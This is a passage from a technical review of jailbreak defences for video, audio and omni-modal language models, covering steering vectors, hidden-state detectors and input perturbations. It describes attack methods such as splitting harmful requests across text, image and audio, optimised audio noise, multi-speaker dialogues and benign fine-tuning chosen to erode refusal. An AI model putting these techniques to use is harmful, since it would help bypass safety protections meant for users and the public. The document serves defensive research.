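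A hidden-state detector will also miss the harmful footage if it relies on the same sampled frames as the language model. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-moderation system that samples at most one frame per second and classifies the resulting hidden states with a small probe. If the probe is not confident enough, a slower model reasons about the probe's output and captions of the frames. This second step may help with ambiguous scenes, but it cannot detect a scene that fell between two sampled frames.

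The most successful test of full coverage used video generators that release their output in short chunks while still producing the rest. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, the guard, to read the generator's hidden states for each chunk before the chunk becomes visible. If the guard's score crosses a threshold, a slower and more accurate video model checks the finished chunk and can stop the stream. Because the guard reads every chunk instead of a sample, it does not skip short events.

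The test used 599 streams of 81 frames each. The table shows the average number of harmful frames that viewers would have seen, and how many frames the slower model had to check in a harmless stream.

| Method | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.25 | 0 |
| Check randomly chosen chunks | 37.20 | about 5 |
| Check chunks that the guard flags | 2.35 | 5.3 |
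| Check every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |

With about the same amount of checking, the guard did far better than random selection. It also stopped 0.4% of harmless streams, compared with 4.4% when the guard could stop a stream without a second check. The comparison somewhat favours the slower model, because it was also one of the five detectors used to label chunks as harmful. In an audit by 50 people, the labels had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 82.8%.

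A filter on the written prompts reduced the harmful frames to zero on this benchmark, because the unsafe prompts described the harmful content openly. The guard is more useful when prompts are less direct. On 154 reworded requests that passed the filter, the undefended generator produced an average of 14.93 harmful frames, and the guard with the slower model reduced this to 2.59.

The approach takes little extra computation because a generator has already computed hidden states for everything it produces. But a model that answers questions about an uploaded video has no hidden states for the frames it didn't sample. To use the same approach, a developer would have to run at least a small encoder over a much denser set of frames, then use its scores to decide which parts the full model should examine. This would still require less computation than giving every frame to the language model.

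### Keeping the evidence through compression

*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (2026) reports that, in experiments on still images, models that withstand manipulated pictures when they keep all their visual tokens become highly vulnerable after compression. The paper attributes this mainly to unstable rankings of which tokens matter, which can cause compression to discard the wrong ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, tested the effect of token selection. They collected manipulated pictures for which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly with all tokens but incorrectly after compression. They then replaced 7.5% of the tokens that the compressor had kept with an equal number that it had discarded. Replacements chosen using the correct answer restored 42.0% of the correct answers, compared with 17.4% for random replacements. In the cases where the answer was restored,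 the encoder's output still contained the necessary evidence.

A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer, so this exchange is not itself a defence. Li and colleagues also tried a defence that makes the choice of tokens more stable across different views of a picture. It made their attack much less effective, but adapting the attack restored some of its effectiveness.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, found that which tokens are discarded also affects jailbreaks. On three still-image benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 54.0% with all tokens. The rate rose to 62.3% with TRIM, which discarded 75% of the tokens based on the user's question. Discarding the same share at random gave 52.7%, so the number of tokens was not the cause. They attribute the rise to TRIM removing mostly background,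 which concentrates the model's attention on the remaining tokens, including harmful ones.

The proposed remedy, Safety-Aware Pruning, finds ten tokens that receive a lot of attention and differ most from a vector computed from a safety instruction. It then replaces some of the least important remaining tokens with randomly chosen discarded ones, and moves 60% of the attention on the ten suspicious tokens to the restored ones. This lowered TRIM's attack success rate to 50.2%. The average score on ordinary tasks fell only from 63.8 to 63.5, and processing time rose from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds.

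This is a good result against jailbreaks, but the method may be wrong for finding hidden harm. It makes the model pay less attention to the suspicious parts of a picture, which a moderation model needs to notice. *SafeWatch* suits moderation better. It scores every video token for its relevance to each safety policy and keeps the most relevant ones, but it can only choose among tokens from sampled frames.

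A hidden-state detector placed before compression would not depend on which tokens are chosen. Cao and colleagues' probe of LLaVA-Video-7B's encoder suggests that this could work, but they used the probe to explain the model's failures and did not test it as a defence. Such a detector would need to be tested on harmless videos from unfamiliar sources, since still-image detectors often raised false alarms on comparable images.

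Cao et al. and Zhu et al. both suggest giving visual tokens more weight when evidence reaches the language model but has too little influence on the answer. Neither group tested this. The closest experiment tested Risk Awareness Injection on Video-SafetyBench, but those videos are mainly about the harmful subject, so it is unclear whether the method would also bring out a small or faint detail.

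## Does steering work when the request is spoken?

Steering can make an audio-language model refuse harmful spoken requests, but the result depends heavily on the source of the vector. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed steering vectors from speech using two techniques developed for text models, and both made Qwen2-Audio comply with more harmful requests. A vector derived from a written refusal made it comply with far fewer. But in a later comparison by another group, this written-refusal method also made the model refuse many more harmless questions.

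Missing evidence is less of a problem with spoken requests than with long videos, because the encoder processes the whole recording rather than a sample. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer of six audio-language models to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that the models had answered. In the middle and late layers of Qwen2-Audio, the classifiers separated the two, yet the model's probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern. The two groups of requests came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have detected differences between the recordings as well as harm. Still, the result resembles the one for video models, which often recognised harm without refusing.

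### Two recipes that raised attack success

Lin and colleagues used a synthesiser to turn 350 harmful questions from FigStep, a benchmark for image-text models, into speech. A language model rewrote each question into a similar harmless one. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. The researchers used 100 of these pairs to compute the vectors and the other 250 as a test set, which they call Figstep-audio. Each recording came with the same typed instruction to give detailed steps in answer to the spoken question.

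The first recipe subtracts the average hidden state on harmful speech from the average on safe speech. The second uses only harmful speech and compares the questions that the model refused with those it answered:

v₁ = μ(safe) − μ(harmful)

v₂ = μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmful, answered)

They then added 0.1v to the hidden states at each layer while the model wrote its answer. The table shows attack success on Figstep-audio.

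| Model | No defence | Safe minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% |

The first recipe made all five models less safe, and the second made four of them less safe.

### Why did the recipes fail?

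Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to speech itself. In Qwen2-Audio, they found that the representations of harmful and safe text questions overlap in the early layers and separate in deeper ones, while those of harmful and safe speech are separate at every layer. They argue that speech therefore has no shared region through which steering could move a request, so the steering vectors only add noise.

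Part of the evidence is a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. The method is designed to keep close neighbours together, but the gaps between clusters need not match real distances. Lin and colleagues also report centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.06 between harmful and safe inputs for speech and 0.67 for text. This measure compares the pattern of similarities inside one group with the pattern inside the other. Moving a whole group further away would not change it, so it cannot show how far apart the groups are. A low value might mean that the difference between a harmful question and its safe counterpart varies a lot from pair to pair, in which case a single average vector would describe that difference poorly.

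A difference of means should also give a clearer direction when harmful and harmless questions are well separated. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) even treats two distinct clusters as the mark of a safe audio-language model, and describes unsafe models as mixing the two kinds of question together.

A simpler explanation for the first recipe is the sign of the vector. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal in text models by adding the harmful mean minus the harmless mean. The first recipe adds the opposite vector, so it may make the model treat a harmful request as harmless and answer it. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, v was (4, 3), the model refused requests that scored above 0.5, and a harmful request at (4, 5) scored 0.96. Subtracting 0.5v lowers the score to 0.46, so the model answers.

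Lin and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which is an inference from their formula, but their results fit it. On Qwen3-Omni, their published scores imply that the first recipe cut refusals from about 92% to 31% on harmful questions and from 1% to zero on harmless ones. Random noise would be unlikely to reduce refusals so consistently across five models. Reversing the sign would be an easy way to test this.

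The sign can't explain the second recipe, whose vector points from answered to refused. The questions a model refuses may differ in topic from those it answers, so the vector may partly encode topic. The examples may also have been poorly sorted. On Figstep-audio, the undefended Qwen2-Audio had a refusal rate of 62.0% and an attack success rate of 51.6%. These add up to 113.6%, so at least 13.6% of its responses counted as both refusals and successful attacks. Some were probably refusals that the judge model misread, since a human check of 500 responses found 43 safe ones that it had labelled unsafe. But the phrase list used to detect refusals also includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", which can appear in a harmful answer that carries a warning. If the same list was used to sort the examples for the second recipe, the "refused" group contained some harmful answers.

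One result, on the base version of Qwen2-Audio, fits neither explanation. This version has had no instruction training. The two recipes lowered attack success from 62.8% to 45.6% with one and 46.4% with the other, but the model still refused harmful and harmless questions about equally often, so its answers may simply have become worse.

The missing control is to run both recipes on typed versions of the same questions in the same models. If the first recipe raised attack success on typed questions too, speech would not be the cause. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* reports that audio and text refusal directions nearly coincide in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which counts against a problem specific to speech.

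### Taking the vector from a written refusal

SARSteer avoids comparing one recording with another. It runs each harmful recording twice, once with the usual typed instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to the instruction. The vector is the average difference:

v = μ(harmful speech, instruction + refusal) − μ(harmful speech, instruction)

Because the recording is the same in both runs, the voice and the topic largely cancel out.

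The second step aims to limit over-refusal. Lin and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the hidden states of safe speech, which finds the directions in which these vary most. With the top ten directions as the columns of a matrix U, they remove the part of v that lies along them:

v⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)v

h′ = h + 0.1v⊥

If v is (4, 3) and safe speech varies mostly along the horizontal axis, the method removes the horizontal part of v and adds the remaining (0, 3), scaled by 0.1.

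SARSteer does not check whether a request is harmful, so it applies the same shift to every input. Lin and colleagues justify this by approximating the model's tendency to refuse as w · h + b, where h is the hidden state. Steering raises this value by 0.1 w · v⊥. If w were the same for all inputs, steering would move harmful and harmless requests equally far towards refusal. The justification therefore holds only if w differs between them, which Lin and colleagues assume but do not measure. A check on 200 recordings found that, before steering, the hidden states of harmful speech lie somewhat further along v⊥ than those of safe speech, but this does not show how strongly steering affects the answers.

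To measure both kinds of error at once, Lin and colleagues use a balanced refusal rate:

balanced refusal rate = ½ × (refusal rate on harmful inputs + 1 − refusal rate on harmless inputs)

The table compares SARSteer with AdaShield and FSD on Figstep-audio. AdaShield and FSD are safety prompts written for image-text models, which Lin and colleagues reworded to refer to audio. A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a balanced refusal rate of 50%.

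| Defence | Qwen2-Audio: attack success | Qwen2-Audio: balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio: attack success | Kimi-Audio: balanced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 70.2% | 15.6% | 61.4% |
| AdaShield | 30.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| FSD | 12.0% | 63.2% | 19.6% | 61.2% |
| SARSteer | 10.8% | 79.95% | 10.0% | 88.8% |

The prompts stop some attacks mainly by making the model refuse more often, whether or not the request is harmful. With FSD, Qwen2-Audio refused 90.0% of harmful questions, up from 62.0%, but it also refused 63.6% of their harmless counterparts, up from 21.6%. The second increase would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark such as AirBench, a general test of audio understanding, where the model with FSD refused only 2.6% of questions.

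SARSteer helped newer models less. It lowered attack success from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral-Mini and from 7.2% to 5.2% on Qwen3-Omni. These models refused at most 1.6% of the harmless questions. On Voxtral-Mini, AdaShield reduced attack success to 2.4%, but the model then refused 54.0% of harmless questions.

The vector also worked against some attacks it was not built for. PAIR has a language model reword a request until the target answers, for instance by presenting it as role play. In a test of only 50 samples, spoken versions of these requests succeeded 58% of the time on undefended Kimi-Audio and 10% of the time with SARSteer.

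### Training the model instead

Yang and colleagues use a similar vector to retrain the model, in a method called RRS (Reshaping Representation Space). They accompany each harmful recording with a typed note saying that the question violates safety policy, which encourages the model to refuse. They subtract the hidden state on a similar harmless question without the note from the hidden state on the harmful recording with the note, and average the differences over 700 pairs to get the vector Δ.

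Some of Δ reflects differences in meaning between the two questions. To reduce this, the method uses the fact that these models usually begin a refusal with "I", as in "I'm sorry". For each coordinate p, it multiplies Δₚ by the weight that connects this coordinate to the word "I". It keeps the coordinates with the largest products and sets the rest to zero. Call the result Δ′. With h₀ as the original model's last hidden state, the training targets are

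harmful speech: h₀ + Δ′

harmless speech: h₀ − Δ′

Training moves the model's hidden states towards these targets and penalises large changes to its weights. It updates only the language model, not the audio encoder. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, training can push harmful and harmless examples in opposite directions because they are labelled. The trained model needs no extra computation in use, but it has to tell harmful from harmless in new requests without labels.

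The table shows the results for plain harmful questions in speech, again with a typed instruction.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, RRS | Harmless questions refused, before | Harmless questions refused, RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Training only the first word of the answer gave similar attack success rates, but over-refusal rose to between 6% and 10%. RRS reduced Qwen-Audio's conversational ability, lowering its AirBench score from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10, but hardly affected the other two models.

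Yang and colleagues claim only that RRS protects against plain questions, and it appears to need a fair amount of data. When Lin and colleagues trained it on their 100 pairs, attacks on Qwen2-Audio succeeded 52.4% of the time, no less often than without a defence.

### Adding a safety trigger to the sound

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides defences against jailbreaks into those that change a model's internal vectors or weights and those that act on the input. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is of the second kind and adds a fixed pattern to every recording before it reaches the encoder. It is therefore not an embedding-space defence, although computing the pattern requires access to the model.

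The encoder receives sound as a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of each frequency band at each moment. Jin and colleagues search for a pattern δ that makes the model refuse jailbreaks, using the loss

L = average over jailbreaks x of loss(model(x + m ⊙ δ), refusal)

where the mask m limits the change to a few frequency bands and ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. To choose the bands, they measure how strongly each one affects refusal and divide by how strongly it affects transcription. The highest ratios belong to bands that can trigger a refusal without making the words harder to recognise.

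Averaged over six attacks, ALMGuard reduced attack success from 52.5% to 16.1% on Qwen2-Audio and from 48.2% to 8.1% on LLaMA-Omni. It works best against AdvWave, an attack that appends specially optimised noise. On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard cut AdvWave's success from 86.4% to 3.1%, but ordinary random noise cut it almost as far, to 3.7%. ALMGuard has a clearer advantage on LLaMA-Omni, where it reduced AdvWave's success to 2.9%, compared with 54.8% for random noise. It did little against requests that persuade through their wording, with one such attack's success on Qwen2-Audio falling only from 47.6% to 46.2%.

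### The defences side by side

Liao and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2-Audio with three sets of spoken jailbreaks. AJailBench distorts the sound, the part of JALMBench they used disguises the meaning or switches language, and SACRED-Bench spreads a request over a dialogue between several speakers. They measured over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest, whose harmless questions seem dangerous. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, and its last column gives the percentage-point change in over-refusal.

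| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| Transcribing the speech first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

The undefended model refused 36.8% of the XSTest questions, and with SARSteer it refused about 78%. This conflicts with the modest over-refusal that Lin and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues took their harmless test questions from the same source as those used to build the defence, which may have made the task easier. Liao and colleagues refitted SARSteer on their own data, which could have produced a worse vector. Until someone tests these explanations separately, a developer can't assume that removing the directions of safe speech keeps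 a model from refusing unfamiliar harmless requests.

AEGIS, Liao and colleagues' own method, first decides whether to intervene. A small network reads the hidden state at a middle layer and estimates the risk g, from 0 to 1. If g passes a threshold, trained adapters change the hidden states at later layers:

h′ = h + αg · B(A(h))

where A and B are small trained matrices. The system keeps raising α until the model meets a set criterion for refusal, so AEGIS works much like a detector attached to a forced refusal. When Liao and colleagues removed the detector and left the adapters on for every input, over-refusal rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3.

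For the comparison, AEGIS was trained without examples from the benchmark under test. On average across all six models, it lowered unsafe answers from 17.9% to 2.6% and raised over-refusal by about 7 points. Voxtral-Small did worse, with 10.3% unsafe answers on AJailBench and 13.2% on JALMBench. Nobody has tested AEGIS against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to keep g low.

### How harmless training can weaken refusal

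A model that refuses harmful spoken requests may stop refusing them after a developer adapts it to a new task. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models on spoken factual questions with harmless answers. They left the audio encoders unchanged and trained only small additions to the language model.

They suspected that some harmless recordings do more damage than others, so they selected the 25% most similar to harmful requests, measuring similarity with three separate encoders. Sentence-BERT compares transcripts, so it captures only the words. WavLM mostly captures the voice, intonation and recording conditions. Whisper captures both the words and the sound. The table shows attack success on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, which they turned into speech.

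| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random 25% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Most similar words | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Most similar sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| Most similar in both | 33.1% | 21.4% | 30.1% |

The closest recordings do not sound suspicious to a person. For example, Whisper encoded a question about when the polio vaccine was developed very similarly to a request for help hacking a company's network.

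Roh and colleagues conclude that the most damaging kind of similarity depends on how a model's encoder and projector process sound. The evidence for this is weaker than for the general loss of safety. Kimi-Audio was trained with ten times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo 3 and more passes over the data, which could account for some of its larger losses. Its results also vary a lot, with attack success of 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7% after training on a randomly chosen 25%, 50% and 75% of the questions. Adding café noise to the most damaging training set reduced attack success from 87.1% to 1.0%. On SafetyBench, a second set of harmful requests, the same training without noise raised Kimi-Audio's rate only from 14.2% to 26.3%.

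In Audio Flamingo 3, the average projection onto the refusal direction at a late layer fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the recordings with the most similar words. Training on transcripts of the same questions left the projection nearly unchanged, and attack success fell to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on transcripts did more damage than training on speech (16.4% against 9.4%), so neither is generally safer. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is unreliable because its "answered" group contained only one request.

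Two remedies helped. Training on the recordings whose words were least similar to harmful requests left attack success at 3.3% in both Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, though it still rose to 5.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues also tried a short system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, on one fine-tuned version of each model. With the prompt, AdvBench attack success fell from 65.6% to zero in Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. These versions could therefore still refuse, but the researchers did not test the prompt on the Kimi-Audio version that reached 87.1% or count refusals of harmless questions.

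If training changes the language model but not the encoder, a detector that reads the encoder's output receives the same embeddings as before. But a detector or steering vector inside the language model relies on hidden states that the training has altered, so a developer would have to test it again.

### What speech carries besides words

A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, accent and apparent age, along with any background sound. An attacker can use these cues to influence a model, and they can also change what a request means. For example, a question about medication doses might deserve a different answer if the speaker is crying or sounds like a child.

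Most of the tests above contain little of this. Lin, Yang, Jin, Roh and their colleagues generated their harmful speech from written prompts with a synthesiser. *AudioGuard* (2026) argues that this step "does not meaningfully introduce audio-native safety challenges", so such tests mainly show whether a defence can handle the transcript in another form. Synthetic voices can also distort the measurements. In Roh and colleagues' data, WavLM placed the harmful prompts in a tight cluster away from the natural recordings, probably because the harmful prompts all came from one synthesiser. A detector trained on such data might learn to recognise the synthesiser instead of harmful content.

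Lin and colleagues tested accents, heavy emphasis and laughter, with 50 recordings of each. Without a defence, only two requests succeeded, both with laughter. With SARSteer, none did. They conclude that these features matter little for safety, but the model also refused almost all of these requests in a neutral voice. Requests that succeed about half the time would have given a better chance of detecting an effect.

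The multi-speaker dialogues in SACRED-Bench are a stronger test of threats specific to sound. They drew unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio in 42.5% of cases, but in only 3.2% when a speech recogniser transcribed them first. The transcript may have made the harm easier to recognise or lost part of the conversation. Transcription is not a general solution, because it made the disguised requests in JALMBench more successful. It also discards tone and background sound, which a defence may need.

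For sounds other than speech, only steering's effect on ordinary use is known. With SARSteer, Qwen2-Audio's AirBench score fell from 7.34 to 7.27 out of 10 for questions about everyday sounds and stayed at 7.36 for music. None of these studies tested a request that becomes harmful only through a non-speech sound. A test could pair the same spoken question with two background sounds, one harmless and one that reveals a crime in progress, and check whether the hidden states and refusals change.

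## What happens when one request is split across text, images, sound and video?

Omni-modal models answer more harmful requests when the user types part of the request and puts the rest in an image, audio recording or video. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, split requests produce a weaker signal along the refusal direction, and a steering method called OmniSteer largely restores the refusals. OmniSteer worked less well on another model, and its published tests do not show whether the model still answers harmless questions about video.

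### The same requests in eleven forms

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang and colleagues built a dataset, AdvBench-Omni, to test whether the channel alone affects refusal. They took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, added 500 harmless ones, and produced each request in 11 forms that use one, two or three channels. The single-channel forms present the whole request as typed text, black text on a white picture, synthetic speech, or a video that shows the text between a blank first and last second.

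For the combined forms, a language model split each request in two. For example, a request for a script that spreads malware became a typed request for a script that does "the task described in the image", and the image contained the words about malware. The model that receives both parts has to combine them to understand the request.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B responded safely to more than 90% of the harmful requests in each single-channel form, but to only about 75% in some combined forms. MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell to about 50%. Wang and colleagues call this measure the refusal success rate, but it covers all safe answers, because the judge model is given only the answer and is instructed to also count harmless answers unrelated to the request.

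The combined forms use more channels than the others, and their typed part sounds harmless. *V-DEAL* found that harmless wording cut refusals by about 39 percentage points when the footage stayed the same. A useful control would split the request across two typed paragraphs, with the harmful task in the second. If safe answers also fell to 75% there, mixing channels would not be the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a request might just confuse the model, but argue that real attackers would split requests this way. They suggest a comparison with inputs that repeat the whole request in every channel.

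Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, come close to this comparison. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each. In the two-channel forms, the text refers to a harmful phrase that a picture, clip or recording contains. In the three-channel forms, the recording and the picture or clip both contain it. A separate question checks whether the model understood the input, and the attack success rate counts only inputs that it understood. These are the averages for five of the 11 models:

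| Model | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

The averages suggest that each added channel makes a model less safe, but they cover different mixes of pictures, videos and recordings. In a closer comparison on MiniCPM-o-2.6, attack success was 15.6% when the whole request was typed, 62.3% when a picture contained the harmful words, 49.8% when a recording did, and 61.3% when both did. Nearly all the increase came from moving the harmful words out of the typed text, and adding a second copy of them made little difference, so in this model, at least, splitting the request seems to matter more than the number of channels.

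### How the refusal signal weakens

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the typed requests and used it to score the other forms in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Under the formula from the first section, the average harmless typed request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Harmful requests in a single channel stayed above 0.9 after layer 16 of 28. Combined requests reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7.

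To find the reason, they computed a separate refusal vector for each form and compared it with the text vector.

| Form | Cosine similarity to text vector | Length relative to text vector |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Speech | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Video | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Text with one other channel | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

A shorter vector means that the average harmful request and the average harmless request lie closer together, not that the hidden states are shorter.

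Both the lost length and the changed angle reduce the gap between the two averages along the text direction:

remaining gap = relative length × cosine similarity

In the two-dimensional example, the text vector is (4, 3), which has length 5. Suppose the vector for a combined form is (0.84, 2.88), which has length 3. The relative length is 3/5 = 0.6. The dot product of the two vectors is 3.36 + 8.64 = 12, so the cosine similarity is 12/(5 × 3) = 0.8.

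| Change to the vector | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Angle only | 0.80 |
| Length only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.48 |

With the measured ranges, the remaining gap would be between 0.45 × 0.73 ≈ 0.33 and 0.72 × 0.86 ≈ 0.62.

Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variance to length and 9.8% to angle. Their appendix adds the variance of a length to the variance of a cosine, which have different units, so the split is not very meaningful. Comparing logarithms is simpler, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. In the example, length accounts for ln 0.6 / ln 0.48 ≈ 70% of the loss, and the two ends of the measured ranges give nearly the same share. Length is still the larger factor, but angle seems to matter more than in the published split.

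Harmful combined requests score about 0.7 on average, and the gap between harmful and harmless ones is at most 0.62. If both figures describe the same layers, harmless combined requests must score roughly 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0 for harmless typed ones. Harmful requests would then be further from refusal than when typed, while harmless ones would be closer to it. D'Incà and colleagues found a similar shift when they attached harmless pictures. A developer who reuses a threshold set on typed requests would therefore miss more harmful inputs, and lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms than it does with text.

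The pictures and videos show only written words, so these results provide little evidence about a photo of a weapon or footage of a crime. Wang and colleagues also had an image generator illustrate the requests. In the later layers, the cosine similarity between hidden states for these pictures and for the typed requests fell to about 0.6, while rendered text stayed above 0.85 in most layers. Part of the difference may come from details that the generated pictures left out.

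### Finding a shared direction

OmniSteer uses one direction for all channels. Wang and colleagues put the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on from the different forms into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This finds the vector u of length one that maximises

(u · v₁)² + (u · v₂)² + …

Because the terms are squared, longer vectors have more influence. In the example, u is about (0.70, 0.71), which is 9 degrees from the text vector and 28 degrees from the shorter combined one.

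The first test of the direction used a fixed steering strength α at layers 15 to 17. The table gives averages over text with a picture, text with speech and text with video.

| Vector | α | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| Text | 0.02 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared | 0.02 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Text | 0.1 | 99.9% | 38.8% |
| Shared | 0.1 | 99.8% | 46.2% |

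At the lower strength, the text vector did almost as well as the shared vector, so it carried over to split requests without any data from the other channels. The shared vector had a clear advantage only at a strength that made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

### Setting the strength at each layer

OmniSteer replaces the fixed strength with a small two-layer network at each steered layer. The network reads the hidden state h and outputs a strength for that input:

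h′ = h + α(h) · v

where v is the shared direction. Write p for the projection of the steered state h′ onto v. The training loss at each layer is then

harmful requests: max(0, τ₊ − p) + λ₁|α|

harmless requests: max(0, τ₋ + p) + λ₂|α|

The first part of the loss is zero for harmful requests once p reaches τ₊, and for harmless requests once p is at or below −τ₋. The second part, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, penalises large changes to the hidden state.

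Suppose τ₊ = 5 and τ₋ = 3. A harmful request with a projection of 2 has a loss of 3, which a push of 3 towards refusal removes. A harmless request with a projection of 1 has a loss of 4, which a push of 4 away from refusal removes. The network can therefore learn to steer some inputs away from refusal. As with SafeSteer, it can mistake a harmful request for a harmless one and steer it in that direction too.

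The networks contribute more than the shared direction. When Wang and colleagues replaced the networks with a fixed strength of 0.2 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 77.2% to 48.2% on a text benchmark and from 98.5% to 63.2% on an image-text benchmark. When they kept the networks but replaced the shared direction with the text vector, the share of safe answers fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

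### How well does OmniSteer work?

Across three models and eight datasets, OmniSteer raised the average share of safe answers to harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2%. The last two columns below use inputs from Omni-SafetyBench, and the text-and-video column uses Video-SafetyBench.

| Model | Average over all sets | Text and video | Text, image and audio | Text, video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
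| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4% → 97.0% | 57.9% → 100% | 52.5% → 99.9% | 53.7% → 99.97% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 80.3% → 94.3% | 84.1% → 99.9% | 64.4% → 99.0% | 54.8% → 99.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 61.1% → 82.1% | 34.6% → 97.8% | 25.5% → 40.9% | 58.4% → 54.9% |

MiniCPM-o-2.6 did not improve on text, video and audio. On text, image and audio, a safety reminder in the prompt led to 63.3% safe answers, which was better than OmniSteer. The training data may explain why this model did so much better on text and video, at 97.8%. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on 400 examples from Video-SafetyBench and tested them on the rest of that benchmark. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, the networks may have learned features of those videos that do not help with other kinds of input.

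The near-perfect scores on the other two models also need a check on harmless inputs. Wang and colleagues report how often the models answered harmless requests in the text, speech and picture sets, but not in the video and three-channel sets. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 85.7% to 77.2% for text and from 86.0% to 76.0% for speech, and did not change for pictures.

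The gap in the evidence is more serious for video, because every request in Video-SafetyBench is harmful and the paper lists no other source of training videos. A network could reach 100% by steering every video towards refusal. There is some evidence against such blanket refusal for pictures with sound, since Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on OmniBench, a set of ordinary questions about them, rose from 40.4% to 42.5%.

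The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues rescored some of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers with a second safety model, LLaMAGuard-3. It rated 100% of the undefended answers on Video-SafetyBench as safe, compared with 57.9% for the first judge. On the three-channel sets, it rated about 72% as safe, compared with about 53% for the first judge. OmniSteer scored higher than the undefended model on every other set with both judges, but on some sets the gap was much smaller with the second judge.

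Pan and colleagues tested more directly whether an image-text defence carries over by applying ShiftDC to MiniCPM-o-2.6. Like the method of Wei and colleagues, ShiftDC compares the model's internal activations with and without the non-text input. It lowered attack success from 62.3% to 39.5% when a picture contained the harmful words, but only from 49.8% to 45.4% for a recording and from 61.3% to 53.3% for both together. For both together, the self-checking defence ECSO lowered attack success to 34.2%, and fine-tuning on an image-text safety dataset lowered it to 25.2%, although that dataset contained no audio. ShiftDC's benefit for pictures largely failed to extend to sound, though this was a test of only one model and one steering method.

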